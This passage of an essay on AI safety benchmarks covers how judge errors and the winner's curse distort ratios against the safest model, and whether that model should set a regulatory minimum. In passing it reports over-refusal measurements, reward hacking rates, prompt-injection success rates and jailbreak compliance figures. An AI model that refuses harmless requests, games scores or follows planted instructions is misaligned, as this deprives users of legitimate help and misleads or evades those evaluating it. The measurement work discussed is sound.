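This is true of false-safe errors. If the judge misses 20% of all violations and makes no other mistakes, it reduces both rates by 20% and their ratio stays the same. False-unsafe errors do not cancel in this way, because they add nearly the same amount to both rates. Suppose the judge flags 1% of safe answers and catches every violation:

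| | System 1 | System 2 | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 0.2% | 0.8% | 4 | 0.60 points |
| Observed violation rate | 1.2% | 1.8% | 1.5 | 0.59 points |

The ratio shrinks from 4 to 1.5, while the difference hardly changes. In general, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − m − f, where m is the false-safe rate and f is the false-unsafe rate. Judge errors therefore distort differences less than ratios when the judge wrongly flags many safe responses but misses few violations, which is how AILuminate's judge is meant to work.

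False alarms pull every ratio towards 1, and so towards a Good. With the judge from the earlier example, which has a false-unsafe rate of 1% and a false-safe rate of 20%, the five models would get these grades:

| Model | True ratio | Correct grade | Observed ratio | Observed grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | Very Good | 0.45 | Very Good |
| B | 0.25 | Very Good | 0.54 | Good |
| C | 0.40 | Very Good | 0.63 | Good |
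| D | 1.00 | Good | 1.00 | Good |
| E | 3.50 | Poor | 2.53 | Fair |

Three of the five grades are wrong, although the judge mislabels only 1% of safe answers. If it mislabeled 9% of safe answers and missed no violations, all five models would be graded Good.

The effect is smaller when the reference rate is far above f, as it is for some AILuminate hazards. If f were 5%, a system at the boundary of Very Good would have a true ratio of about 0.37 instead of 0.5 on weapons, where the reference rate is 24.4%, and only about 0.09 on hate, where the reference rate is 11.1%. The offsetting that Ghosh and colleagues describe would therefore work moderately well for weapons and badly for hate.

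If f is the same for both systems, a tester can correct the ratio by subtracting it from both observed rates before dividing:

true ratio = (observed rate of system − f) ÷ (observed rate of reference − f)

The false-safe rate cancels out, so the tester only needs to know f. In the example with observed rates of 1.2% and 1.8%, the correction recovers the true ratio of 0.25 between the safer system's rate and the other's. Like the correction for a single rate, it is very sensitive to small errors in f. Outsiders can't easily measure f for AILuminate because MLCommons keeps the judge confidential to prevent developers from using it as a filter to get a perfect score.

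The pull towards 1 makes the four Very Good grades in the main English results and OLMo's Poor more reliable than the eight Goods. If f is equal for all systems, a system with an observed ratio below 0.5 has an even lower true ratio, and a system with an observed ratio above 3 has an even higher true ratio. Some of the Goods, however, may belong to systems that are much safer or less safe than the reference.

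But f may differ between systems, since a judge mislabels careful answers more often than flat refusals. Suppose the reference and another system both have a true violation rate of 2%, and the judge catches every violation but also flags 1% of the reference's safe answers and 5% of the other system's. The observed rates are then about 3% and 6.9%. The ratio is 2.3, so the other system is graded Fair even though it is as safe as the reference.

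### Other reference scores

A reference score can also come from the system being tested. The draft version 0.5 of MLCommons's jailbreak benchmark measures how far a system's safety under attack falls below its own baseline.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has reported a model's failure rate as a multiple of other models' rates without assigning a grade. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

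The jailbreak result is also a ratio of about 12, which would be far into AILuminate's Poor range. Because CAISI gave both percentages, readers can see that R1-0528 complied with nearly every request, that the gap was 86 percentage points, and that the ratio was close to the 12.5 it would have been if the model had complied every time. A judge with a false-unsafe rate of 1% would have made little difference to rates this far apart.

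CAISI's reference models were leading American systems, whereas AILuminate uses the safest small open models. CAISI's choice suits a comparison between two countries' models, but the multiples don't show how R1-0528 compares with other models that anyone can download. A company choosing an open model to build on would need that information.

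## The statistics of using the best observed score

A reference point based on the safest model measured would contain error even if the judge were perfect. Every measured violation rate depends partly on luck, through which prompts the tester drew and, as Ghosh and colleagues note, through random variation in a system's answers to the same prompt. The model with the lowest rate is usually a safe model that was also lucky, so its rate will tend to rise on a new set of prompts.

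### Ten equally safe models

Suppose ten models all have a true violation rate of 0.5%, and each answers 1,000 prompts. Each model has 5 violations on average, but the counts vary. The Poisson distribution, a standard approximation for counts of rare events, gives the probability P(X ≥ k) that a model has at least k violations. The lowest of the ten counts is at least k only if all ten are, so

expected lowest count = P(X ≥ 1)¹⁰ + P(X ≥ 2)¹⁰ + P(X ≥ 3)¹⁰ + …

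= 0.935 + 0.662 + 0.264 + 0.046 + 0.003 + … ≈ 1.9

The "best" model therefore has an observed rate of about 0.19%, and a typical model looks about 2.6 times as bad even though all ten are equally safe. The highest count averages about 8.7, so the least lucky model looks more than four times as bad as the luckiest. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in league tables of neighbourhoods or firms, where estimates are too favourable at the top and too unfavourable at the bottom.

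The number of models and the number of prompts both affect the size of the error:

| Equal models compared | Lowest rate, 1,000 prompts | Typical rate ÷ lowest | Lowest rate, 12,000 prompts | Typical rate ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38% | 1.3 | 0.46% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.19% | 2.6 | 0.40% | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.08% | 5.9 | 0.36% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 9.5 | 0.35% | 1.4 |

Testing more models makes it more likely that one of them gets a very lucky result. Using more prompts reduces the role of luck, but with 100 models and 12,000 prompts each, a typical model still looks about 1.4 times as bad as the best one.

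The error is small when violations are common. If the ten models all had a true rate of 20%, the lowest observed rate on 1,000 prompts would be about 18%, and a typical model would look only 1.1 times as bad as the best one. The error therefore grows as models become safer, unless the tests use more prompts.

### The winner's curse

Statisticians call this error the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, studied it for policies and medical-style trials, where researchers pick the treatment that did best and then report its measured effect. A treatment's estimate is unbiased if researchers choose the treatment beforehand, but becomes biased when they choose it because its estimate was the highest.

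Ordinary confidence intervals fail for the same reason. If the options are equally good and their estimates are independent and normally distributed, a 95% interval around the winner's estimate contains the winner's true value about 95% of the time with two options, 78% with ten and 28% with fifty. When Andrews and colleagues corrected the estimates from a fundraising experiment that tested several offers to match donations, their estimates for the best offer fell below the conventional interval.

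The bias depends on how close the competitors are. It nearly disappears when one option is far better than the others, because luck then has almost no influence on which one wins. Among the five invented models, A had 24 violations and B had 60, a gap of almost four standard errors if the results are independent, so selection has little effect on A's score. The bias is largest when all the options are equally good, as in the example with ten equal models.

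The top of a public leaderboard often resembles the worst case. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined 14 benchmarks of coding, customer service and other abilities. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, two of 173 entries shared the lead with 79.2% in February 2026. The researchers estimated that this score was 0.9 percentage points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that.

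Across the 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a test with only 50 tasks. These benchmarks measure ability, so luck makes the best score too high, while on a safety test it makes the lowest violation rate too low.

### A confidence interval for the ratio

Even if the tester chose the reference model beforehand, the relative ratio is uncertain because both counts vary. When two systems answer equal numbers of prompts and have a and b violations, their ratio is a ÷ b. The usual method calculates the interval on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is approximately

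standard error of ln(a ÷ b) = √(1/a + 1/b)

For B against A, the ratio is 60 ÷ 24 = 2.5 and the standard error of its logarithm is √(1/60 + 1/24) = 0.24. Multiplying and dividing the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.24) gives a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 4.0. With A as the reference, the lower end would fall in AILuminate's Fair grade and the upper end in its Poor grade.

The logarithm keeps the interval above zero and treats both systems alike. The ratio for A against B is 0.4, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.64, and these values are the reciprocals of those for B against A.

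Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller violation count, which is the reference's when the reference is a very safe model. In the example, A's 24 violations account for about 71% of the variance. A tester could therefore give extra prompts only to the reference model. If A had 240 violations on 120,000 prompts, the interval would narrow to 1.9–3.3 but still cover two grades. To keep the whole interval below 3 at the same violation rates, each model would have to answer about 81,000 prompts.

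Smaller tests can produce the same ratio while providing almost no information. Five violations against two also give a ratio of 2.5, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 13.

### Answering the same prompts

The formula assumes that the two counts vary independently. Most benchmarks give every model the same prompts, and some prompts are difficult for all of them. If c is the number of prompts on which both systems break the rules, the standard error becomes

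√((a + b − 2c) ÷ (a × b))

Suppose 18 of A's 24 violations were on prompts where B also failed. The interval for the ratio narrows from 1.6–4.0 to 1.7–3.6. If B had failed on all 24, the interval would be 1.8–3.4, so even complete overlap would leave the grade uncertain. A reader needs the results for each prompt to calculate this interval, because c can't be calculated from the two totals.

Shared prompts also reduce the winner's curse. An unusually easy set of prompts lowers every model's violation rate, so it gives no model an advantage. Only the luck that affects the models differently remains. The figures for ten equal models assume independent results and would be less extreme if many of the models' violations occurred on the same prompts.

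Closely related prompts are not independent, even when every model answers the same ones. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on MMLU, with 57 subjects and 100 ways of presenting each question. When they treated every answer as separate evidence, they could give each model a single rank. When they treated each subject's average as one observation, some models' possible ranks overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth.

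The second analysis allows for the possibility that other models would have done better on other subjects. AILuminate's equivalent of a subject is a hazard category, of which it has only 12. Its 12,000 prompts can support a precise comparison on those 12 hazards but a much less precise one on hazards in general.

### When the reference has no violations

The ratio can't be calculated if the reference model has no violations. If the tester treats it as infinite, a model with one violation gets the same score as a model with 500. If ten models each have a true violation rate of 0.5%, the chance that at least one has no violations on 1,000 prompts is about 6.5%. With 100 such models, it is about 49%.

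One common fix is to add half a violation to each count. Five violations against none then gives a ratio of 5.5 ÷ 0.5 = 11, with an interval from about 0.6 to 200. Adding a whole violation gives 6. The estimate depends heavily on the added number, which the tester chose for convenience.

A better method uses only how the violations divide between the two systems. If the systems were equally safe, each violation would be equally likely to come from either. When all five violations come from one system, the 95% interval for the ratio starts at about 0.9 and has no upper limit, so the data are barely compatible with equal safety. With 60 violations against none, the interval would start at about 16, which is strong evidence of a difference even though the ratio is still undefined.

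A tester can also report the difference in rates. If one system has five violations on 1,000 prompts and the reference model has none, the difference is 0.5 percentage points. Or the tester can replace the reference model's zero with an upper bound, which is 0.3% by the rule of three. The first system's observed rate is about 1.7 times that bound. Using the bound avoids penalising other systems for the reference model's luck, but the bound is higher when the test has fewer prompts, so a small test produces a lenient reference.

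### Which models could be the safest

A benchmark can list every model that cannot be statistically distinguished from the best, instead of naming a single winner. The statistician Jason Hsu developed a method for this, called multiple comparisons with the best, in the early 1980s. It compares each option with the best of the others and widens the confidence intervals to allow for the number of comparisons. For violation rates, a model stays on the list unless its rate is clearly above the lowest rate among the other models.

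If the lowest of ten counts is 2, a rough version of this method removes only models with about 11 or more violations. A model with a true violation rate of 0.5% has a count that high on 1,000 prompts only about 1% of the time, so the method would usually keep all ten equal models. Applied to the five invented models, it keeps only A.

Other methods give every model a range of possible ranks. The economists Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm developed one for comparing neighbourhoods, countries and hospitals. *csranks* (2024) is a software package that implements such methods, and *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies their approach to chatbots. The calculation has three steps:

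1. For each pair of models, calculate a confidence interval for the difference, widened to allow for the number of pairs.
2. Treat the order of a pair as settled only if the interval excludes zero.
3. Set a model's best possible rank at 1 plus the number of models that are clearly better, and its worst possible rank at the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse.

On a leaderboard of 20 models, a model with three clearly better and twelve clearly worse could rank anywhere from 4th to 8th.

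Xu and colleagues instead drew repeated random samples of tasks and ranked the models again each time. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders ranked first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-ranked entry did so in 26.4%. Using intervals that covered 80% of each entry's ranks, they found a top group of 13 entries with overlapping intervals. The group grew to 29 entries when the intervals covered 99%.

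*Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a simpler rule that can give models the same rank if their intervals overlap. This rule can miss real differences. If two models have 60 and 85 violations on separate sets of 12,000 prompts, their individual 95% intervals overlap, but the difference is about 2.1 standard errors and would be significant in a single comparison.

A list of possible winners shows the uncertainty but does not provide a single reference rate. A model is also more likely to share first place on a small test, because the test can miss its faults. A benchmark that uses such lists should therefore also publish the violation rates and the number of prompts.

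Very large tests have the opposite problem, since they can detect differences too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin below which two models count as equivalent, and use 2 percentage points of accuracy as an example. That margin would be far too wide for the invented safety test, where it would count A and D as equivalent even though D's violation rate is ten times A's.

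### Correcting the reference rate

Splitting the prompts is the simplest way to remove the bias. The tester chooses the model with the fewest violations on one half and uses its rate on the other half as the reference. With ten equal models, the chosen model's expected rate on the second half is 0.5%, its true rate. If the prompts include several wordings of one scenario, the tester must keep them in the same half.

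Splitting the prompts in half makes the tester more likely to choose the wrong model and leaves fewer violations from which to estimate its rate, so the estimate is less precise. If A and B had 12 and 30 violations on the second half, the interval for their ratio would widen from 1.6–4.0 to about 1.3–4.9. The result also depends on how the prompts are divided. AILuminate has separate practice and hidden prompts, so MLCommons could choose the reference model on the practice prompts and measure it on the hidden ones. Developers may have tuned their models on the practice prompts, which could affect the choice but would not give the chosen model an advantage on the hidden prompts.

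Using the second-best model as the reference, as AILuminate does, reduces the bias without discarding data. The second-lowest of ten equal models has 2.8 violations on average, compared with 1.9 for the lowest, so a typical model looks 1.8 times as bad as the reference instead of 2.6 times. Pooling the three lowest gives a similar average of 2.7. Like the achievable benchmark of care, both methods still select models for their low scores.

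The effect of using the second-best score also depends on the number of candidates. With three equally safe models, the second best is the middle score, which has almost no bias. With two, it is the unluckier model's score, which would average 6.2 violations and make the reference too lenient. When the models differ in safety, the second best may also be much less safe than the best, as D is compared with C among the small invented models.

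Shrinkage uses the spread of all the scores to estimate how much of it is luck:

adjusted score = average + w × (observed score − average)

w = (observed variance − variance expected from chance) ÷ observed variance

Suppose the violation counts of ten models average 5 and have a variance of 10. Chance alone would produce a variance of about 5, so w is 0.5 and a model with 1 violation gets an adjusted count of 3. If the observed variance were only 5, w would be zero and every model would get an adjusted count of 5.

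Shrinkage works well if the true rates follow the distribution the method assumes. In data on social mobility in American neighbourhoods, Andrews and colleagues found that the usual form of shrinkage reduced the winner's curse but did not eliminate it. Shrinkage can also hide a truly exceptional model by pulling its score towards the average. Like a percentile, the adjusted score depends on which other models are included.

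The method that Xu and colleagues propose estimates the bias by resampling. From 500 tasks, it draws 268 at random with replacement, finds the new winner and measures how far that model's score in the sample exceeds its score on the full test. It repeats this thousands of times, scales the average excess to the size of the full test and subtracts it from the winner's score. The researchers compared this with other corrections on 100 simulated benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew every model's true score:

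| Correction | Average error in the winner's score (percentage points) | Root mean square error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Resampling fewer tasks | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Resampling the full number of tasks | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Repeated splitting into halves | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Splitting removed almost all the bias, but resampling fewer tasks had a smaller overall error because its corrections varied less. The differences in overall error were modest. The simulation used success rates far from zero, so it does not show which correction works best when a reference model has only two violations. Resampling cannot help if the reference model has no violations, because every sample of its answers will also have none.

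Resampling can also correct too much. In a simulation of two models 10 points apart, the winner's true bias was less than 0.01 points, but resampling subtracted about 0.18 points.

Larger tests reduce the bias, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to bring the expected bias down to 0.5 points, and about 63,000 to bring it down to 0.1 points.

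None of these methods corrects for a judge that is more lenient towards one model. If a judge misses 40% of one model's violations and 10% of everyone else's, that model is more likely to have the lowest rate, and it keeps its advantage on the second half of the prompts and in every resample. People would have to relabel some of that model's answers to find the error.

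## Should the safest model set the minimum standard?

Even an unbiased estimate of the safest model's violation rate doesn't show that other developers should have to match it. The argument that they should has four premises:

1. At least one developer has reached this level of safety.
2. Other developers could reach it at an acceptable cost.
3. A minimum standard should require whatever developers can achieve at an acceptable cost.
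4. The score reflects safety in use.

In the five-model example, model A would set the minimum standard at a 0.2% violation rate, and the developers of the other four models would have to improve or withdraw them. A regulator who accepts the argument needs to know only what rate is achievable, and doesn't have to estimate how much harm each rate would cause. Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates too unreliable to base a release decision on.

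### Has anyone reached this level?

There may be no single safest model, because different models can do best on different benchmarks. The security company Gray Swan compares models on 17 benchmarks in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. Another benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on that benchmark, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time.

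A regulator could set the standard by combining the best result on each benchmark, but perhaps no model would meet all of it. Suppose model X has violation rates of 1% on fraud and 5% on privacy, and model Y has rates of 4% and 2%. The standard would be 1% on fraud and 2% on privacy, and both models would fail. The first premise would then be false, because no model has achieved both rates.

A defender of the standard could reply that each developer can copy the other's better defence, which is plausible if the defences are separate filters. It is less plausible if they come from training, because training that improves one behaviour can make another worse. Taking all the limits from one model is safer, because at least one product is then known to meet them together. That model's scores must also be due to more than a lucky draw of prompts.

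### Could others reach it?

The safest model shows that its level of safety is technically possible, but not how much work another company would need to reach it. Adam Gleave, who heads the AI security-testing nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates that safeguards take about a year of iteration before they are ready for a product (*Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast). He thinks the remaining work is an engineering and business problem that needs no research breakthrough.

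The cost also depends on the hazard. Gleave points out that biology has a fairly clear line between harmful and harmless requests, so a developer can refuse a wide range of doubtful ones without losing much business. In computer security, harmful code often resembles ordinary code, and programming brings in much of the revenue. Protecting a model against use in cyberattacks may therefore cost a developer much more than protecting it against biological misuse.

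Small companies have a further disadvantage if most of the cost is fixed. If a team and its filters cost $10 million a year, a company with 10 billion requests a year pays 0.1 cents per request, while one with 20 million pays 50 cents. AILuminate partly avoids this problem by taking its reference from small models that anyone can build on. A regulator could also let small companies buy safeguards from a larger one, which would reduce the cost but make more products depend on the same defence.

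Some safeguards don't transfer to open-weight models. A developer can run a filter on its own servers, but someone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out. Open-weight models were among the worst in Gray Swan's tests of both reward hacking and prompt injection. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives prompt-injection rates of 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

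Other defences remain in place when the weights are released. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models, although Gleave says that few want to alter the most expensive stage of training. Until such methods can match the safeguards of closed models, a regulator has to choose between two standards. One based on what open-weight developers can achieve would be more lenient for the models that nobody can recall after release, while one based on the safest closed model could amount to a ban on open-weight models. The choice depends on the harm that open models cause and the benefits they bring, so knowing what is achievable isn't enough to settle it.

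A safeguard may also be adequate for today's safest model but not for a more capable one. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that developers have no agreed way to decide how safeguards should strengthen as capabilities increase. By the equation for expected harm, a model whose violating answers are ten times as harmful causes the same harm at a tenth of the violation rate. If model A were the less capable one, its limit of 0.2% would have to fall to 0.02% for the more capable model.

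### Should a minimum require whatever is achievable?

The safest model may still be too dangerous. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested 22 earlier models, it got past the safeguards of every one, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which assesses companies as well as models, concluded that even the strongest performers lacked adequate safeguards and independent oversight. Its successor, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A company could rank well ahead of those three and still be below an acceptable level.

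The earlier chatbot's violation rate had to stay below about 0.027% to keep serious incidents to one a year. All five models exceed that limit, and even model A's rate would lead to about seven incidents a year.

The natural reply is to use the safest model as one of two limits:

required violation rate = the lower of the safest model's rate and the highest tolerable rate

Applying this rule requires estimating harm, which the argument was meant to avoid. But the estimate can be rough if it only has to show whether the safest model is far too dangerous.

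The rule can also seem too strict. If society would tolerate 100 incidents a year, the tolerable rate is about 2.7%. Model D, with 73 incidents a year, would meet that rate but exceed the 0.2% limit set by A. The case for excluding D is that matching A would prevent about 66 incidents a year. Whether this justifies excluding D depends on how serious the incidents are and what users would lose, so the argument relies heavily on the words "at an acceptable cost" in the third premise.

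### Does the score reflect safety in use?

A model can lead a safety ranking by refusing too much. Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark checks for this by pairing each of its roughly 1,000 harmful prompts with a similar harmless one. It covers weapons, political violence and crime. A panel of language models judges each answer against questions written for that prompt. The accompanying paper, *FORTRESS* (2025), reports an average risk score and an over-refusal score for each model, both from 0 to 100, with lower scores better:

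| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet would set the standard if only the risk score counted, although it had the highest over-refusal score in the study. Its refusal rate in everyday use would be much lower, because the study's harmless prompts are deliberately close to harmful ones. Companies have since replaced the models in the study.

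The usual remedy is to compare only models that meet a usefulness floor. If the floor were an over-refusal score of at most 10, o1 would become the reference, with a risk score of 21.69. If the limit were 5, o1 would narrowly fail and Gemini 2.5 Pro would become the reference, with a risk score of 66.29. A small change in the floor can therefore triple the permitted risk when few models are available. A regulator should fix the floor before seeing the results and check how much the reference changes if the floor moves slightly.

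*Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han et al., 2025) instead combines safety and capability in one ranking, based on a model's distance from a perfect score on both. A model that scores 1.0 for safety and 0.2 for capability has the same average as one that scores 0.6 on each, but it ranks lower because its distance from a perfect score is 0.80, compared with 0.57 for the balanced model. This discourages developers from neglecting either quality, but a gain in capability can still make up for a loss of safety. A minimum standard shouldn't allow that trade, so it works better as a separate floor for safety.

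The safest model doesn't always get its score by refusing more harmless requests. The HELM Safety scores that the Future of Life Institute retrieved in November 2025 include XSTest, which checks how models handle harmless requests that look dangerous. GPT-5 and Grok-4 both scored 0.97 on XSTest, although GPT-5 was far ahead on HarmBench. But all six models scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on XSTest, so the test may be too easy to show how much they differ in over-refusal. Gleave recalls asking Claude Fable 5, one of the best-protected models, how sake is fermented. The system treated this as a biology question and passed it to a less capable model.

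Safety scores can mislead in ways other than over-refusal. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed mainly test known risks with predetermined prompts, and only 72 state which risks they leave out. They warn that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. They also point out that GPT-2, a very early OpenAI model, could not give useful help with weapon design, whereas GPT-5 might. GPT-2 would be a poor choice of safest model because its limits come from a lack of ability, and nobody could build a useful product with the same limits.

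Once a score becomes compulsory, developers will also train their models to improve it. Hidden prompts make this harder, but a model can still become safe on the tested hazards and dangerous on others. The fourth premise is therefore the weakest, unless regulators also collect evidence from real use.

### The ratchet effect and yardstick competition

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) observes that developers usually report whether a new model is safer than their previous one. If a regulator required each new model to be safer than the last, each improvement would make the next target harder to meet, which economists call the ratchet effect. A developer able to cut its violation rate from 2% to 0.5% might release a model at 1.5% and save the rest of the improvement for later.

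The economist Martin Weitzman analysed the effect in 1980. In a simple version of his model, a firm earns a bonus b for every unit by which its performance exceeds a target, and the target then moves part of the way towards the result:

next target = current target + λ × (result − current target)

An extra unit of performance earns b now but raises later targets, which costs the firm part of its future bonuses. If r is the interest rate at which the firm discounts the future, the net reward is

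b × r ÷ (r + λ)

If the target moves halfway towards each result and the interest rate is 10%, the firm keeps only a sixth of the bonus. The incentive to improve is strongest when the regulator ignores the firm's past results in setting the target.

Andrei Shleifer proposed another solution in 1985, which he called yardstick competition. Instead of paying a regulated monopoly according to its own costs, the regulator compares it with similar firms elsewhere:

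price for firm i = average cost of the other firms

The firm's own costs don't affect its price, so it keeps everything it saves. Shleifer showed that identical firms would then choose the efficient level of cost. If the firms differ in ways the regulator can observe, the regulator can adjust the comparison. A safety regulator might do the same when comparing a medical assistant with a tool for novelists.

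A safety regulator could apply the idea with a fee:

fee = k × (own violation rate − average rate of the other models)

Suppose k is $1 million per percentage point. In the five-model example, the developer of E would pay about $6.1 million and the developer of A would receive about $2.4 million. The fees and payments sum to zero across the five developers, and each developer gains the full $1 million for every percentage point it removes.

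This fee would give the leader a reason to keep improving, which a plain minimum doesn't because the safest model meets it by definition. If A only had to match its safest rival, its developer could let A's violation rate rise from 0.2% to B's 0.5% and still pass. The fixed limit for AILuminate's top grade partly addresses this problem. The leader may also want to raise the minimum if meeting it would be more expensive for its rivals.

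Yardstick competition fails if the firms collude. Suppose five developers agree to stay at a violation rate of 2%, but one breaks the agreement and cuts its rate to 0.5%. If each of the other four has to match the average of its rivals, its limit falls only to about 1.6%, but if it has to match the safest rival, its limit falls to 0.5%. Because one defector is enough to tighten it, a standard based on the safest model is harder to keep lax through collusion, but it also gives one company a great deal of influence over everyone else's costs.

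### The floor in the US Clean Air Act

Since 1990 the US Clean Air Act has based limits on toxic air pollution on the best-performing factories. In the previous 20 years, regulators had to start from the health risk of each pollutant and had set standards for only seven. Congress therefore told the Environmental Protection Agency to begin with what factories were already achieving. The minimum strictness of a standard, known as the floor, depends on the kind of source:

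- Existing sources must at least match the average of the best-performing 12% in their category. If the category has fewer than 30 sources, the average covers the best five.
- New sources must at least match the best controlled similar source.

The agency can't relax the floor because of its cost, but considers cost when deciding whether to go further.

The rule for existing sources would average all five invented models, because there are fewer than 30. The limit would be 2.1%, which only E would fail, so an average of "the best" can be very lenient when the group is small. A new model would have to meet A's rate of 0.2%. Separate rules make sense for factories, because it is cheaper to design a control into a new plant than to add it to an old one. They would make less sense for a chatbot if its developer could add the same filter to an old model as to a new one.

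A factory's emissions vary from test to test, so a limit equal to the leaders' average would often fail the leaders themselves. The agency therefore commonly adds a margin:

limit = average + t × s × √(1/n + 1/m)

Here s is the standard deviation of the results, n is the number of results in the average and m is the number of runs in a later compliance test. The agency usually chooses t so that a source that performs as well as the leaders would pass 99% of the time.

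Safety tests have the same problem. If A's true rate is exactly 0.2%, it will have more than its original 24 violations, and so fail its own standard, in about 45% of repeat tests. Allowing for chance in both the original test and the repeat gives a limit of about 24 + 2.33 × √(24 + 24), or 40 violations, which raises the standard from 0.2% to about 0.33%.

Even the best sources may still be too dangerous, so under the law the agency must also examine the remaining risk within eight years of setting a standard and tighten the limit if public health requires it. According to the agency, emissions of toxic air pollutants fell by 74% between 1990 and 2017. Vehicle rules account for part of this drop, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the floor alone.

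### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan introduced its Top Runner programme in 1998 to make cars and appliances use less energy. For each type of product, officials start from the most efficient model on the market and consider how much the technology is likely to improve. They set a target for several years later, usually between three and ten. A manufacturer complies if the average across its sales meets the target:

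average efficiency = sum of (units sold × efficiency) ÷ total units sold

The early results exceeded the government's forecasts:

| Product | Period | Forecast improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Televisions with picture tubes | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Computers | 1997–2005 | 83.0% | 99.1% |

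These figures support the second premise, since whole industries caught up with or passed the early leaders. They don't show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Computers were becoming more efficient around the world, and a target that everyone beats easily may have been too lenient.

The delay before the target applies would help AI developers who need a year to build safeguards. The sales average would work less well. Suppose a company handles 90% of its requests with a model that has a violation rate of 0.1%, and 10% with one at 1.1%. Its average of 0.2% would match A. Averaging is reasonable for electricity, where total consumption matters, but a person who wants help with a weapon can choose the model with the higher violation rate. A standard for deliberate misuse should therefore apply to each product separately.

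### GAMAB on French railways

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". A new transport system must be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one:

total risk of new system ≤ total risk of equivalent existing system

"Globally" means that a lower risk in one respect can compensate for a higher risk in another. Suppose an existing metro line causes 2 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres. A driverless line with 0.5 from collisions and 1.2 from door accidents would pass, even if the old line had fewer door accidents.

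The European railway standard EN 50126 describes GAMAB as a comparison with "any equivalent existing system". This could mean one suitable system or every such system, and only the second reading requires a new system to be at least as safe as the safest existing one. On the first reading, a series of new lines could each pass without being safer than the one before. GAMAB therefore protects passengers against a decline in safety but doesn't require improvement. It also assumes that the existing system was acceptable, which is easier to defend for a railway with decades of accident records than for a chatbot released last year.

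### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards

In July 2026, FAR.AI published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, together with a leaderboard that applies it. The standard lists types of attack that a leading model should withstand, and includes only those that other developers already defend against in products on the market. A model therefore doesn't have to match the top score, but its developer can't excuse a failure by saying that nobody knows how to prevent it.

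This design makes the first premise easy to defend and gives some support to the second. FAR.AI tested four leading models from US companies and found that two withstood the whole test, while the other two had serious weaknesses. The standard therefore requires only a combination of defences that some products already have. The result doesn't establish what the same protection would cost the other two companies.

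FAR.AI describes the standard as a floor and says that passing it doesn't certify a model as secure. The first version leaves out more complex and expensive attacks, according to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The test also doesn't measure how useful the answers would be to a real attacker. FAR.AI proposes the standard as a condition for public contracts and as a way to decide which models need closer testing. It is well suited to both uses because a failure is still informative.

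The first leaderboard doesn't include open-weight models. Gleave says FAR.AI tests them too, but is still working out a fair standard for them and plans to add a section. Until then, a country that adopted the standard could push misuse towards models the standard doesn't cover. Gleave expects this to happen if American companies all adopt the best available safeguards.

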